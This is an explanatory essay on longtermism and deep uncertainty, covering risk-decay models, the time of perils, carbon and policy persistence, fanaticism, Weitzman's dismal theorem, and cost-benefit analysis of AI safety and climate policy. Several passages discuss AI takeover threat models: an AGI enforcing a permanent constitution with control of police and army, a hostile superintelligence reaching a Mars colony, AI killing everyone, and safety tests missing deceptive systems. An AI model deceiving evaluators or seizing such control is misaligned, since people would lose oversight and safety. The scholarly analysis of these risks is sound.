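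We also don't know $r$, and averaging over our uncertainty raises the expected value of the longtermist option. Suppose $r$ is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million a year. At the average rate, about 0.5%, a difference would last 200 years. But the two possible rates give durations of 100 years and a million years, which average about 500,000 years. Tarsney finds that giving even small probabilities to space settlement and to a very low $r$ can make the longtermist option better in expectation, although nearly all its value then depends on unlikely outcomes.

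Neither model includes the possibility that civilisation lasts but does not stay good. Tarsney suggests that societies might drift back and forth between good and bad institutions, in which case ensuring their survival would have an expected value near zero. He doubts that the good and bad periods would balance so exactly, but thinks the possibility deserves investigation.

### Why high risk can make prevention less valuable

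It seems obvious that preventing a catastrophe is more important if catastrophes are likely. Thorstad shows in the same paper that this can be wrong. He divides the future into centuries, each with the same value $v$ if humanity survives it, and assumes a constant risk of extinction $r$ per century. If we survive the present century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is

$$v + v(1-r) + v(1-r)^2 + \dots = \frac{v}{r}$$

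Suppose an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction $f$ and leaves later risks unchanged. It raises our chance of surviving the century by $fr$, so its value is

$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv$$

Halving this century's existential risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%. An action that instead removes a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is high, because a civilisation that escapes one catastrophe will probably soon meet another. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth half a century if the risk is 2%, but five years if it is 20%.

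On these assumptions, no action that affects only this century's risk can be worth more than one century. If the risk is a constant 20% per century, even lowering it to 18% in every century is worth only five ninths of a century.

A century of human life is still worth a great deal, since it contains ten billion lives on Greaves and MacAskill's restricted assumptions. If AI accounts for half of all existential risk, and $1 billion averts 1% of AI catastrophes, then $f$ is 0.5% and the spending saves 50 million lives in expectation, at $20 each. Thorstad accepts that some projects may be worth funding for their benefits to people alive today. His result mainly undermines the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than anything else.

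The result changes if later centuries are worth more than this one. The table gives Thorstad's figures for the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, as multiples of the value of the present century.

| How the value of a century grows | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| In proportion to time | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| With the square of time | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
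| With the cube of time | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million |

Growth makes prevention more valuable, but it also makes a high level of risk weaken the case for prevention more. With cubic growth, as in Tarsney's model of space settlement, someone who believes the risk is 20% should value the same proportional cut about a million times less than someone who believes it is 0.2%. Longtermists who believe we are in great danger therefore have a weaker case for reducing the risk, unless they also expect the danger to pass.

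### Whether the danger will pass

Many of them do expect it to pass. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a civilisation has the technology to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control it. Suppose this period lasts $N$ centuries, with a risk of $r$ in each, and that the risk then falls permanently to a lower level $q$. Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a fraction $f$ as

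$$fv\left[1-(1-r)^N\right] + fr(1-r)^{N-1}\,v\,\frac{1-q}{q}$$

The term after the plus sign is the chance that the cut gets us through the whole dangerous period, multiplied by the value of the safe future that follows. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.1%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the danger lasts ten centuries, the same cut is worth 2.8 centuries, and if it lasts 50, the cut is worth 0.1 centuries. Similarly, a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, and is safe afterwards, should spend a lot on protection. If the danger lasts all year, protection for one day hardly improves the person's chance of surviving the year.

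Thorstad examines three reasons to expect a short period of danger and doubts all of them. Sagan and the philosopher Toby Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but they say little about how or how fast. Closer cooperation between countries would help, since each government now considers mainly its own citizens. But India and China each already contain more than a sixth of the world's people, so a world government would consider less than six times as many people as either of their governments does now. Thorstad thinks the risk has to fall by much more than a factor of six.

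A second reason is that as people get richer, more consumption adds less to their welfare, while they have more to lose from a catastrophe. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's (2020) growth model, a society that allocates its resources optimally would, under certain conditions, spend enough on safety to push existential risk towards zero. A comment under the forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* gives a simpler version, in which people keep paying for safety until the cost of reducing risk further equals the benefit.

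Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner treats consumption as the source of the danger, whereas those who worry most about extinction blame technology. Research meant to make us safer can also add to the risk. For example, a machine that deflects asteroids away from Earth could deflect them towards it. Countries also have an incentive to let others pay for safety, as they do with climate change.

The remaining reason is that people on several planets could not all die in one local disaster. Living on several planets would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the natural risk for the next century at only one in 10,000, compared with one in six for all existential risks. A hostile superintelligence that controlled the Earth could probably reach a colony on Mars.

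These objections show that nobody has established that the risk will fall, but it still might. Greenblatt's answer about population, which he says has the same structure as a reply by the researcher Carl Shulman, requires only that a very large future not be vanishingly unlikely. The same reasoning applies to safety. If there were a 10% chance that the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.01% a century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth about 16 centuries in expectation, even if the other 90% added almost nothing.

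Thorstad leaves open whether AI itself could end the period of danger, for example by putting one body in charge of managing every other risk. If so, humanity might be mostly safe once it survives the arrival of powerful AI. But if each new generation of AI systems creates new ways to lose control, the danger could last as long as people keep developing them. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive do not settle which is more likely.

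### Extinction lasts, but survival may not

Human extinction would be permanent because nobody would be left to reverse it, but civilisation, which is what Tarsney's fourth condition concerns, could return without humans. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill estimates a more than 50% chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation on Earth if most other mammals survived. He also estimates a chance of around 50% that aliens would settle our part of the universe if no civilisation from Earth did. If these other civilisations would be as good as ours, he says, preventing human extinction might be worth 75% less than if the region would otherwise stay empty.

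The size of this correction depends on how far ahead we count. If the chance of a replacement species on Earth is 50% over 500 million years and is spread evenly, it is only about 0.14% in the first million years. Replacement species therefore hardly affect an estimate that covers only a million years, like Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, but they matter if we count the whole future of the planet.

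AI raises a different difficulty because Tarsney defines his target state as the existence of an intelligent civilisation within our reach. As MacAskill points out, an AI system that killed everyone would probably go on to build its own civilisation. By Tarsney's definition, the world would then still be in the target state. To use Tarsney's model for AI takeover, we have to define the target as a civilisation we would value, and then judge how much better it would be than one run by AI, which we cannot infer from the permanence of extinction.

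Surviving one danger also leaves humanity exposed to the next. In a reply to Mathers, the economist Philip Trammell argues that Greaves and MacAskill had already answered one of Thorstad's papers with the example of funding asteroid-detection telescopes, whose long-run benefits are easier to estimate than those of AI safety work. He says he is not defending longtermism itself. Another participant replied that many longtermists also expect AI to transform or destroy the world soon. On that view, the telescopes may be useful for only about three decades, until AI makes human efforts to watch for asteroids irrelevant.

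### How long avoided emissions make a difference

The effects of emitting carbon dioxide last much longer than those of most government actions. The oceans absorb part of each tonne over decades and centuries, reactions with sea-floor sediments remove more over thousands of years, and the weathering of rocks removes the rest over hundreds of thousands of years. According to the IPCC's 2013 assessment, 15 to 40% of emitted carbon dioxide stays in the air for more than 1,000 years, depending on total emissions. If emissions stopped, the temperature would stay roughly constant for centuries, because the effects of the slow loss of carbon dioxide from the air and the slow warming of the deep ocean would nearly cancel.

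Sea levels respond even more slowly. In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC estimated that over 2,000 years the sea would rise by 2 to 3 metres if warming peaked at 1.5°C, 2 to 6 metres at 2°C, and 19 to 22 metres at 5°C. It had low confidence in these amounts, but high confidence that the sea would keep rising for centuries to millennia and stay high for thousands of years. The response is slow because heat takes a long time to reach the deep ocean and ice sheets take a long time to melt.

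Physically, the climate therefore meets Tarsney's condition of persistence. Complement persistence depends on what people do. If someone invents a cheap way to remove carbon dioxide, people might remove in 2080 an extra tonne they emitted in 2026, and the air would then contain the same amount as if they had never emitted it.

Tarsney does not apply his model to climate change, so the following extension is not his. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does $d$ dollars of harm every year, economists discount future harm at a rate $\delta$, and there is a probability $c$ each year that later events cancel the difference made by avoiding the tonne. The value of avoiding it is approximately

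$$\int_0^{\infty} d\,e^{-(\delta + c)t}\,dt = \frac{d}{\delta + c}$$

The rate of nullifying events has exactly the same effect as a discount rate. Rennert and colleagues' social cost of $185 at a discount rate of 2% corresponds to a constant harm of $3.70 a year. Real harm would change with population, income and temperature, so these figures only illustrate the effect of persistence.

| Chance of cancellation each year | Value of avoiding a tonne, 2% discount rate | Value with no discounting |
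|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $176 | $3,700 |
| 1% | $123 | $370 |
| 5% | $53 | $74 |

With ordinary discounting, a policy that costs $100 a tonne is worthwhile if $c$ is below 1.7% a year, which means the difference has to last at least about 60 years on average. A government can therefore justify the policy without knowing anything about the year 3000. A longtermist who refuses to discount has to know whether the difference will last for a century or a millennium, because the policy is worth ten times as much if it lasts for a millennium. The same difficulty arises with AI, but for climate, physics sets an upper limit on how long the difference can last.

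The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide today saves the cost of removing it later. If removal cost $100 a tonne in 50 years, that saving would be worth $37 today at a 2% annual discount rate. Removal also would not quickly restore an ice sheet that had already melted.

But harm can end before its physical cause does. A rising sea forces people to build walls or abandon cities. A thousand years later, the sea may still be high while nobody living inland is worse off for it. So even for sea-level rise, physicists can predict how long the sea will stay high much better than anyone can predict how long it will harm people.

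### Whether human choices last

A climate policy has to survive elections before its effect on the climate can last. The same is true of AI laws and safety standards. It is hard to measure how long such choices matter, because popular policies pass more easily and also last longer.

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff avoided this problem in *Persistence in Policy* by studying close votes. States where a measure won 50.5% of the vote should be much like states where it won 49.5%, so later differences between them are probably due to the result. He tracked more than 800 policies put to close referendums in American states since 1900. Passing a referendum made a policy over 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 and even 100 years later. He found evidence that people stop paying attention to an issue after the vote, so policies stay in place, or stay absent, regardless of what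 voters later want.

That is much more persistence than we would expect if politics were constantly changing. If the difference faded at a constant rate, a gap of 40 percentage points after a century would mean a rate of about 0.9% a year. This is low enough for the climate policy above to be worthwhile at a 2% discount rate, but nearly 70 times Tarsney's threshold for space settlement. The rate apparently falls with time, since the gap is similar after 20 years and after 100, perhaps because fragile policies disappear early. No one can extend this result to 10,000 years, and a policy can remain in place after it has stopped doing any good.

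Economists have claimed to find effects that last several centuries. Melissa Dell (2010) compared districts on either side of the boundary of the *mita*, a system under which Spain forced people in Peru and Bolivia to work in mines between 1573 and 1812. Households inside the boundary consume about 25% less today than those outside it. Other researchers have linked medieval persecution and ancient farming methods to present attitudes.

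Morgan Kelly's *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019) casts doubt on much of this work. Neighbouring places resemble each other in many ways, so a map of almost any historical feature may match a map of some modern outcome by chance. Kelly examined 27 studies from leading journals and replaced the historical feature with artificial random patterns in which nearby places had similar values. In most of the studies, these patterns often explained the modern outcome better than the real history did. Schötz made a related objection to the retracted study of climate damage, which treated neighbouring regions as more independent than they were.

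Trammell reports that Thorstad cites Kelly and a 2021 review by Jaime Sevilla as reasons to doubt that past events have had lasting effects. Thorstad also notes that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Trammell answers that a city can regain its old population and still be smaller than it would have been without the bombing. If the bombing set Hiroshima's growth back ten years, the city might stay ten years behind indefinitely, and its recovery alone doesn't rule this out.

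Kelly's criticism leaves few reliable measurements of effects beyond a century. It does not show that history has no lasting effects, and it does not apply to studies of close referendums, which don't rely on matching maps. Some religions and legal traditions have lasted much longer than a century, but a list of these omits the movements that were meant to last and didn't. Tarsney suspects that reforms of institutions and values are generally easier to undo than extinction, and more likely to happen later anyway, so he expects efforts to prevent extinction to have longer effects.

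### Whether advanced AI could make institutions permanent

MacAskill thinks this view relies too much on the past. Leaders die, their successors have different values, and new inventions or foreign rivals upset their plans. But unpredictable change can stop, as it does when a roulette ball settles in a slot. He argues that AGI could remove several of these causes of change within decades, so choices made in our lifetimes might last as long as civilisation does.

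His main example, from *AGI and Lock-in* by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, is a constitution enforced by AI. A dominant government would train an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution. The government would give the AGI control over the police and the army, which by then would consist largely of machines, and store copies of it in many places so that no single disaster could destroy them all. As the working copies learned and changed, officials or machines would restart the original to check whether the others still had the same aims.

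Forethought also describes how people might make values permanent without such a constitution. A ruler who could upload his mind to a computer would never have to hand over power. Parents and companies might choose the values of the people and machines they create, so that no new generation would rebel. People might alter their own minds to make a political or religious belief unshakeable. MacAskill is not confident that any of this will happen, but he expects uncertainty about how good the future will be, measured by variance, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover.

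The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, objects to the version of the argument in MacAskill's earlier book. He says that MacAskill confuses two processes. In one, a single immortal power takes over the world and forbids change. In the other, competition in a stable universe gradually favours whatever values spread best. A person who helps to write the constitution of a world government might shape the future for a very long time. But if competition decides, the same values may win whatever we do now, in which case our actions would have no lasting effect on the outcome, even if the outcome itself lasts.

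The constitution also has to survive every failure that its designers did not foresee. If the chance of failure were 1% a century, it would last 10,000 years on average, but no one has ever operated such a system, so we can't estimate that chance from experience. Copying and checking can prevent accidental changes in the AGI's aims but cannot correct a mistake in the original. A rival power with better technology could also overthrow the arrangement. MacAskill answers that technological progress must eventually end, and that by then one power might control the world or defence might have become much easier than attack. These are claims about the limits of future knowledge, and Popper gave us reason to distrust such claims.

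If MacAskill is right, AI policy could have effects far more durable than those of any past law, but bad institutions would last as long as good ones. A world dictatorship enforced by an AGI might protect humanity from nuclear war and engineered diseases, and so produce the low risk that longtermists hope for, but the dictatorship would itself be an existential catastrophe. Climate policy could become more durable too. MacAskill suggests that two countries might build their military and police machines to obey a treaty that neither could then break. Governments could in principle use such a treaty to limit emissions, and they could not leave it as the United States left the Paris Agreement.

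## What weak predictions justify doing

Nobody knows whether an AI could enforce a constitution for 10,000 years, or how much people in 2300 will suffer from the carbon dioxide we emit today. But people often have good reason to act on weak predictions. A homeowner who thinks there is a one in 500 chance of a fire this year doesn't expect to claim on their insurance, but is still sensible to buy it. Longtermists make a similar case for reducing existential risk, though often with much smaller probabilities.

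### Averaging over unknown rates

In Tarsney's models, spending $1 million on existential risk does more good than spending it on health programmes only if nullifying events are rare enough. Since nobody knows how rare they are, the expected value has to average over the possible rates. Tarsney sets minimum probabilities for a few favourable assumptions, rather than a probability for every rate, and argues that it would be overconfident to go any lower.

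He gives at least a one in 1,000 chance that humanity will settle other stars. If it does, he gives at least a one in 1,000 chance that nullifying events happen no more than once in a million years. If both are true, the longtermist option does about 47 million times as much good as the health programmes. Even if it did no good otherwise, its expected value, as a multiple of theirs, would be at least

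$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \times 4.7 \times 10^{7} = 47$$

Including more exotic futures raises the figure much further. An example in Thornley's *Summary* adds a one in a million chance that people will use nearly all the energy of each star they settle to run computers with $10^{25}$ happy minds. The longtermist option then does over 100 billion times as much good as the health programmes.

The possibility of a low rate matters more the further ahead we look. If the annual rate of nullifying events is at first equally likely to be 1% or one in a million, and none has happened after 1,000 years, the odds are about 22,000 to 1 that the lower rate is correct.

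The minimum probabilities are matters of judgement. An anonymous reviewer of Tarsney's paper suggested that the chance of futures with star-powered computers or very fast space travel might be as low as $10^{-1000}$, which would make them irrelevant. Tarsney considers this overconfident but admits that the evidence doesn't clearly refute it. The multiple of 47 requires space settlement but neither of those futures.

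### Whether tiny probabilities should decide

On Tarsney's cautious figures, giving $1 million has a two in 100 trillion chance of saving humanity. Nearly all the expected value also depends on a one in a million chance that people will settle the stars and that events that would cancel the gift's effect are very rare. Multiplying these probabilities gives about $2 \times 10^{-20}$. Someone who gave to such projects all their life should be almost certain that their gifts would make no difference to the far future.

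Many philosophers think it is a mistake to let probabilities like these decide what we should do, and they call the willingness to do so fanaticism. In a story by Bostrom, an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet in exchange for a fantastic reward later. However unlikely Pascal thinks it is that the mugger will keep his promise, the mugger can offer a reward large enough to give the deal a positive expected value.

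The main reply is that avoiding fanaticism has strange consequences too. Most people would prefer a 99% chance of saving 1,000 lives to the certainty of saving one, and would probably accept a slightly lower chance of saving a million. Suppose it is always worth giving up 1% of the probability for a benefit 1,000 times as large. After about 4,600 such trades, we have to prefer a $10^{-20}$ chance of saving an unimaginable number of lives to the certainty of saving one. To avoid that conclusion, we must either refuse one of the trades, even though it barely lowers the probability and multiplies the benefit by 1,000, or deny that a series of improvements always adds up to an improvement.

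This is a strong argument against any sharp cut-off. It is weaker against the view that additional lives gradually matter less once there are enough of them, because on that view the later trades are bad. One objection to that view is that it implies saving a million people matters less if the universe already contains a great many.

A probability can also be tiny because one donor's contribution is small. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 million lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe by one in 100 million, but 1,000 such grants lower it by one in 100,000. If every donor dismissed their contribution as too small to matter, nobody would fund a project that was clearly worthwhile for the group. Voting and cutting one's own emissions also have small individual effects that add up across many people. But adding donors doesn't make it more likely that people will settle the galaxy.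 The charge of fanaticism is therefore much more serious when an argument depends on unlikely futures than when it depends on small contributions.

Tarsney suggests measuring how much a choice depends on long shots by ignoring each option's best and worst outcomes, up to some probability, and finding the probability at which the choice changes. On cautious assumptions, that probability might be $10^{-18}$ or less. It might be $10^{-8}$ or more for someone who thinks that $1 million buys a one in ten million reduction in risk and that each of the favourable assumptions about space is more likely than not to be true.

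He has also proposed a rule that lets people ignore small probabilities in some cases, but not when they are very uncertain about how much value the world contains apart from their choice. He thinks we are probably uncertain enough that the rule would still require us to reduce existential risk when doing so has the highest expected value. He says this conclusion is not particularly robust, because other reasonable estimates would reverse it.

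### Weitzman's argument about extreme warming

Climate economists have had a similar dispute. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) argued that a small chance of disastrous warming could matter more to climate policy than the choice of discount rate. Weitzman started with 22 studies that the IPCC had cited in 2007, which on average gave a 5% chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 7°C.

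He then allowed for carbon that warming would release from frozen ground and other soils. Climate sensitivity is roughly $1.2/(1-g)$, where $g$ is the strength of the feedbacks, so 7°C corresponds to a $g$ of 0.829. Adding an estimated 0.067 for the released carbon gives

$$\frac{1.2}{1 - 0.829 - 0.067} \approx 11.5°\text{C}$$

A small addition to the feedbacks therefore makes an extreme case far worse. Weitzman rounded his results to a 5% chance that a doubling of carbon dioxide eventually causes more than 10°C of warming, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

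Weitzman's theoretical argument doesn't depend on those numbers. A distribution has a fat tail if the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly as they become more extreme. Weitzman argued that limited data tend to produce fat tails, because we cannot learn from a short record how often very rare events happen. Each further loss of income also hurts more as people become poorer. If the harm grows fast enough relative to the fall in probability, the expected loss is infinite. He called this result the dismal theorem.

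Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, gives a simplified version. Let $c$ be the share of normal consumption that people have left after a disaster. Suppose that near zero its probability density is proportional to $c^k$ and the harm is proportional to $c^{1-\alpha}$, where a higher $\alpha$ means that people are more averse to risk. Leaving out constant factors, the expected harm from all outcomes in which people keep at least a share $\epsilon$ is

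$$\int_{\epsilon}^{1} c^{\,k+1-\alpha}\,dc$$

If $k$ is 1.5 and $\alpha$ is 2.5, this never exceeds one unit. If $k$ is 1 and $\alpha$ is 3.5, it is 18 units if we count only outcomes in which people keep at least 1% of normal consumption, 198 if we lower that cutoff to 0.01%, and 1,998 at 0.0001%. The total grows without limit as the cutoff falls, so the answer depends on which disasters the economist leaves out.

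Weitzman avoided an infinite result by giving the survival of civilisation a very large but finite value. The recommended policy then depends heavily on that value. In one of his examples, people should be willing to give up 83% of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends life.

### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus objected that if the harm had no limit, we would have to spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting Earth were $10^{-1,000,000}$. Philosophers make the same objection to fanaticism. Nordhaus argued that near-total loss of consumption should count as extremely bad but not infinitely bad, since societies accept tiny risks of disaster when preventing them would be ruinously expensive.

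Nordhaus also criticised Weitzman's climate figures, which averaged the 95th percentiles of the studies. If the studies use at least partly independent evidence, combining them should make extreme values less likely. Nordhaus then used 400,000 years of ice-core data to estimate an upper limit for climate sensitivity of about 12°C. This estimate is probably too high, because warming itself released carbon dioxide in the past, so Nordhaus considered it a safe upper limit. Such a limit rules out an infinite expected loss from warming, though 12°C would still be a disaster.

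Later evidence on climate sensitivity favours Nordhaus. The IPCC's 2021 range implies roughly a 5% chance that sensitivity exceeds 5°C, whereas Weitzman gave the same probability to values above 7°C, before counting the carbon that warming itself would release.

Nordhaus's most important objection is that the dismal theorem includes no policies. An asteroid that nobody could stop might create a huge expected loss but give us no reason to spend money on it. To justify mitigation, economists need to know how much it reduces the chance or severity of extreme warming. Nordhaus concluded that the theorem's conditions probably don't hold for climate change, but that rare disasters sometimes matter a great deal and economists should account for them.

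### How far the parallel holds

Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen possible catastrophes besides climate change, and Nordhaus mentioned "robotic enslavement". Weitzman considered climate change the most worrying, but said this might be little more than raw intuition. He compared it in detail only with genetically modified crops and asteroids. He worried about warming because people were running an unprecedented experiment and had little theory or experience from which to estimate the worst it could do. Those reasons apply at least as strongly to AI.

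Weitzman's argument resembles the case for preventing an AI catastrophe this century. Both start from probabilities of a few per cent that experts cannot estimate well. Weitzman thought it arbitrary to ignore disasters below some probability, because the least likely ones might matter most. But even someone who ignored very unlikely disasters would have a strong reason to cut emissions if there were a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming, and to work on AI safety if there were a 3% chance of extinction. Someone who objects to the AI figures only because they are small and imprecise should also object to Weitzman's.

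The resemblance doesn't extend to arguments from space settlement, which depend on the enormous value of what people might create rather than on the loss of what they already have, which was Weitzman's concern. They also depend on probabilities many orders of magnitude smaller than his 5% and 1%.

Mitigation also has a more predictable effect on the worst outcomes. If a policy halves the increase in radiative forcing, it roughly halves the warming whether climate sensitivity is 3°C or 10°C, so it prevents the most warming when the climate is most sensitive. An AI safety test may help least in the worst cases, because it may catch clumsy systems and miss the ones that are good at deceiving people. So Nordhaus's question about what a policy does to the worst cases is harder to answer for AI.

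### The precautionary principle

A government might distrust all these probabilities and look for a rule that doesn't need them. Suppose one government has to decide whether to add clean technology subsidies to its carbon tax. Another has to decide whether to make AI developers pass independent safety tests before releasing powerful systems, or to order a two-year pause in building more capable ones.

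According to the precautionary principle, we should guard against serious harm without waiting for proof that it will happen. Governments accepted a mild version in the Rio Declaration of 1992. They agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage.

The mild version is a good answer to anyone who wants to do nothing until scientists know exactly how sensitive the climate is, or until an AI system has caused a disaster. It supports a carbon tax, and safety tests if they are cheap. It doesn't help the first government choose between a tax alone and a tax with subsidies, since both are precautions. It also doesn't help the other government decide whether a pause is "cost-effective", because that requires an estimate of how much harm the pause would prevent.

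A stronger version forbids any activity that might cause a catastrophe until its supporters show that it is safe. This would stop developers from releasing powerful AI systems. But a pause might also cause a catastrophe by letting a less careful rival build the first dangerous system, and nobody can show that it won't. Climate policy has the same problem if it subsidizes nuclear power stations or burying carbon under the ocean floor because, as Weitzman pointed out, these solutions carry extreme risks of their own. The strong version then forbids every option unless we compare how likely the catastrophes are, which it was supposed to make unnecessary.

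Choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad doesn't help much either. Human extinction is possible with or without a pause, so the two options tie under this rule.

### Choosing policies that work in many futures

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed a more practical method for deep uncertainty, called robust decision-making. Analysts run computer simulations of each policy in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for policies that do reasonably well in most of these futures and work out what would make each policy fail. They often find better options this way. In a flood-defence example in BSPS's *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, planners might consider a new arrangement of walls as a result.

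*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) describes how Robalino and Lempert applied the method in 2000 to the climate choice above. They simulated many households and firms choosing energy technologies, and compared a carbon tax, a subsidy and a combination of the two. Some inputs were very uncertain, so they used 1,611 sets of plausible values, each representing a possible future. For each policy in each future, they calculated the regret, meaning how much worse it did than the best policy for that future.

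Robalino and Lempert found that combining subsidies with a tax can work better than a tax alone if people differ in what they want from a technology and if wider use makes it either cheaper or better understood. Even a government with no trustworthy probabilities can use this finding, by looking for evidence on whether these conditions hold for clean technologies. Robalino and Lempert also mapped which probabilities would favour each policy. The combination was better if severe climate damage and these effects of wider use were both at least moderately likely.

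A small example with invented scores shows what the method could do for AI. A score of 100 is the best possible result, and anything below 50 is unacceptable.

| Policy | Systems are safe anyway | Tests would reveal the faults | Tests would miss the faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| Tests before release | 90 | 80 | 20 |
| Two-year pause | 40 | 70 | 60 |

Having no rules is acceptable in one future, while tests and a pause are each acceptable in two. The example therefore rules out doing nothing, but leaves both tests and a pause as options. To choose between them, the government should investigate whether tests would miss dangerous faults.

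Mogensen and Thorstad worry that counting futures reintroduces probabilities, because counting them equally has the same effect as treating them as equally likely. The result then depends on how someone drew up the list. If the government splits "systems are safe anyway" into two futures, one with fast economic growth and one with slow, tests are acceptable in three futures out of four and a pause in only two. If it splits the last column instead, a pause is acceptable in more futures than tests are.

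They suggest an answer for analysts who count sets of probabilities instead of futures. Exactly one future will happen, but the evidence may not make any single set of probabilities correct, in which case a count of such sets would not be a hidden probability. They are unsure how convincing readers will find this answer, and it doesn't help with a list of futures like the one in the table.

They also object to judging policies by regret. Suppose the AI government accepts a regret of up to 20 points, so tests and the pause again pass in two futures each. Then someone proposes a fourth policy, which scores 95 if tests would reveal the faults and zero otherwise. The regret of the pause in that future rises from 10 to 25, so the pause now passes in only one future and loses to tests, although the scores of both policies are unchanged. A fixed standard, such as a score of at least 50, avoids this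 problem. It also suits catastrophes better, since human extinction is a catastrophe even if no available policy could have prevented it.

Mogensen and Thorstad do not conclude that robust decision-making is the right rule. They note that nobody has yet observed its long-run results, so its record cannot justify using it for long-term policy. The method is most useful for finding out which disagreements matter to a decision. When a decision depends on how likely the worst future is, as in the AI example, we still have to judge that likelihood.

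### What waiting to learn would cost

Both governments could wait for better evidence. Weitzman pointed out that for the climate, waiting and acting early each carry risks. Carbon dioxide accumulates in the air and the full warming takes centuries to appear, but money spent on unnecessary power stations is hard to recover.

Suppose the subsidies would prevent 100 million tonnes of emissions a year at $100 a tonne. Waiting five years saves $50 billion. At Rennert and colleagues' central estimate of $185 a tonne, the extra emissions do $92.5 billion of harm, so waiting loses $42.5 billion overall. At their low estimate of $44 a tonne, the harm is only $22 billion, so waiting gains $28 billion. If these are the only two possibilities, and the government can drop the subsidies later without further cost, it should start now unless it thinks the low estimate is more than 60% likely to be right.

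The harm from delaying AI safety tests depends on when the danger begins. Suppose AI already has a 0.1% chance each year of killing everyone, and tests would prevent a tenth of that risk. A five-year delay then adds about 0.05 percentage points to the risk, or four million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people. If today's systems pose no such risk, a delay causes no deaths until more capable ones arrive. The government cannot be sure it will recognise when that happens, and it could not correct a mistake that killed everyone.

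A pause in AI development makes developers wait rather than the government. Patients may die for lack of treatments that AI would have helped to find, and the pause makes later systems safer only if researchers use the time well. Governments can reduce the harm from waiting, on AI or climate, by deciding in advance what evidence would change their policy. A law could require stricter tests once AI systems reach certain abilities, or raise a carbon tax if emissions fall too slowly.

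### Counting only people alive now

Governments can also avoid the problems of predicting the distant future by leaving it out of their analysis. In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2024) argue that the case for preventing catastrophes does not depend on longtermism. They think one leading longtermist argument goes too far, because it would have governments impose extreme sacrifices on people today for tiny reductions in existential risk. Democratic governments can't base their policy on that, but they can use ordinary cost–benefit analysis. Shulman and Thornley propose that governments fund every project against catastrophes that passes this analysis, once it also counts what citizens would pay for altruistic reasons.

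The method is the one that governments use for road safety. If each of 330 million Americans would pay $100 to avoid a one in 100,000 chance of death, removing that risk is worth $33 billion to them. This is the same as valuing each life saved in expectation at $10 million. In general, the benefit is

$$B = \Delta p \times N \times V$$

where $\Delta p$ is the fall in each person's risk of death, $N$ is the number of people and $V$ is the value of a life. For the United States, $N \times V$ is $3.3 \times 10^{15}$ dollars, so spending $1 billion is worthwhile if it lowers everyone's risk by at least one in 3.3 million.

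The next table applies this formula to $1 billion of AI safety work. The figures are illustrative and not Shulman and Thornley's own. The first two risks are the median estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 from the 2022 forecasting tournament.

| Risk that AI kills everyone | Benefit if $1 billion prevents 1% of cases | Benefit if it prevents 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (AI specialists) | $990 billion | $9.9 billion |
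| 0.38% (superforecasters) | $125 billion | $1.3 billion |
| 0.001% | $330 million | $3.3 million |

The spending passes on either group's estimate, even if it prevents only one catastrophe in 10,000. On the superforecasters' estimate, though, it passes only narrowly, and would fail if the benefit were halved to account for the many people alive today who will die of other causes before 2100. At a risk of 0.001%, the spending fails in both columns.

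The calculation counts only people alive today, but it still requires estimates of the probability of catastrophe and of how much the money reduces it. It also assumes that the work doesn't increase the risk. AI researchers have the weakest evidence for these estimates. The value of a life is less of a problem because governments already use such figures, though they come from choices about small risks. Someone without $10 million couldn't pay it to avoid certain death, so the formula works only for small changes in risk.

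Mitigation can also be worthwhile for its benefits in the first 50 years alone. If a tonne of carbon dioxide did the same harm every year, $117 of its $185 social cost at a 2% discount rate would fall within that period, which is enough to justify a policy that costs $100 a tonne. The true figure is probably below $117, because harm grows as the planet warms. The $185 also includes harm to people all over the world, so a government that counted only its own citizens would find fewer climate policies worthwhile.

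The same problem affects spending on AI safety. A country of five million people would get one sixty-sixth of the benefits in the table, so it would reject some projects whose benefits to the world well exceed their cost. Agreements to share the cost would help in both cases.

Counting future people can change how much we should spend. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of $10^{14}$ future lives, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion would be worth $1 trillion at $10 million a life, compared with $3.3 million if we count only Americans alive now. Shulman and Thornley worry about longtermist policy because of this gap. Someone could give future people some weight without accepting the larger figure, but would then have to say how much weight to give them.

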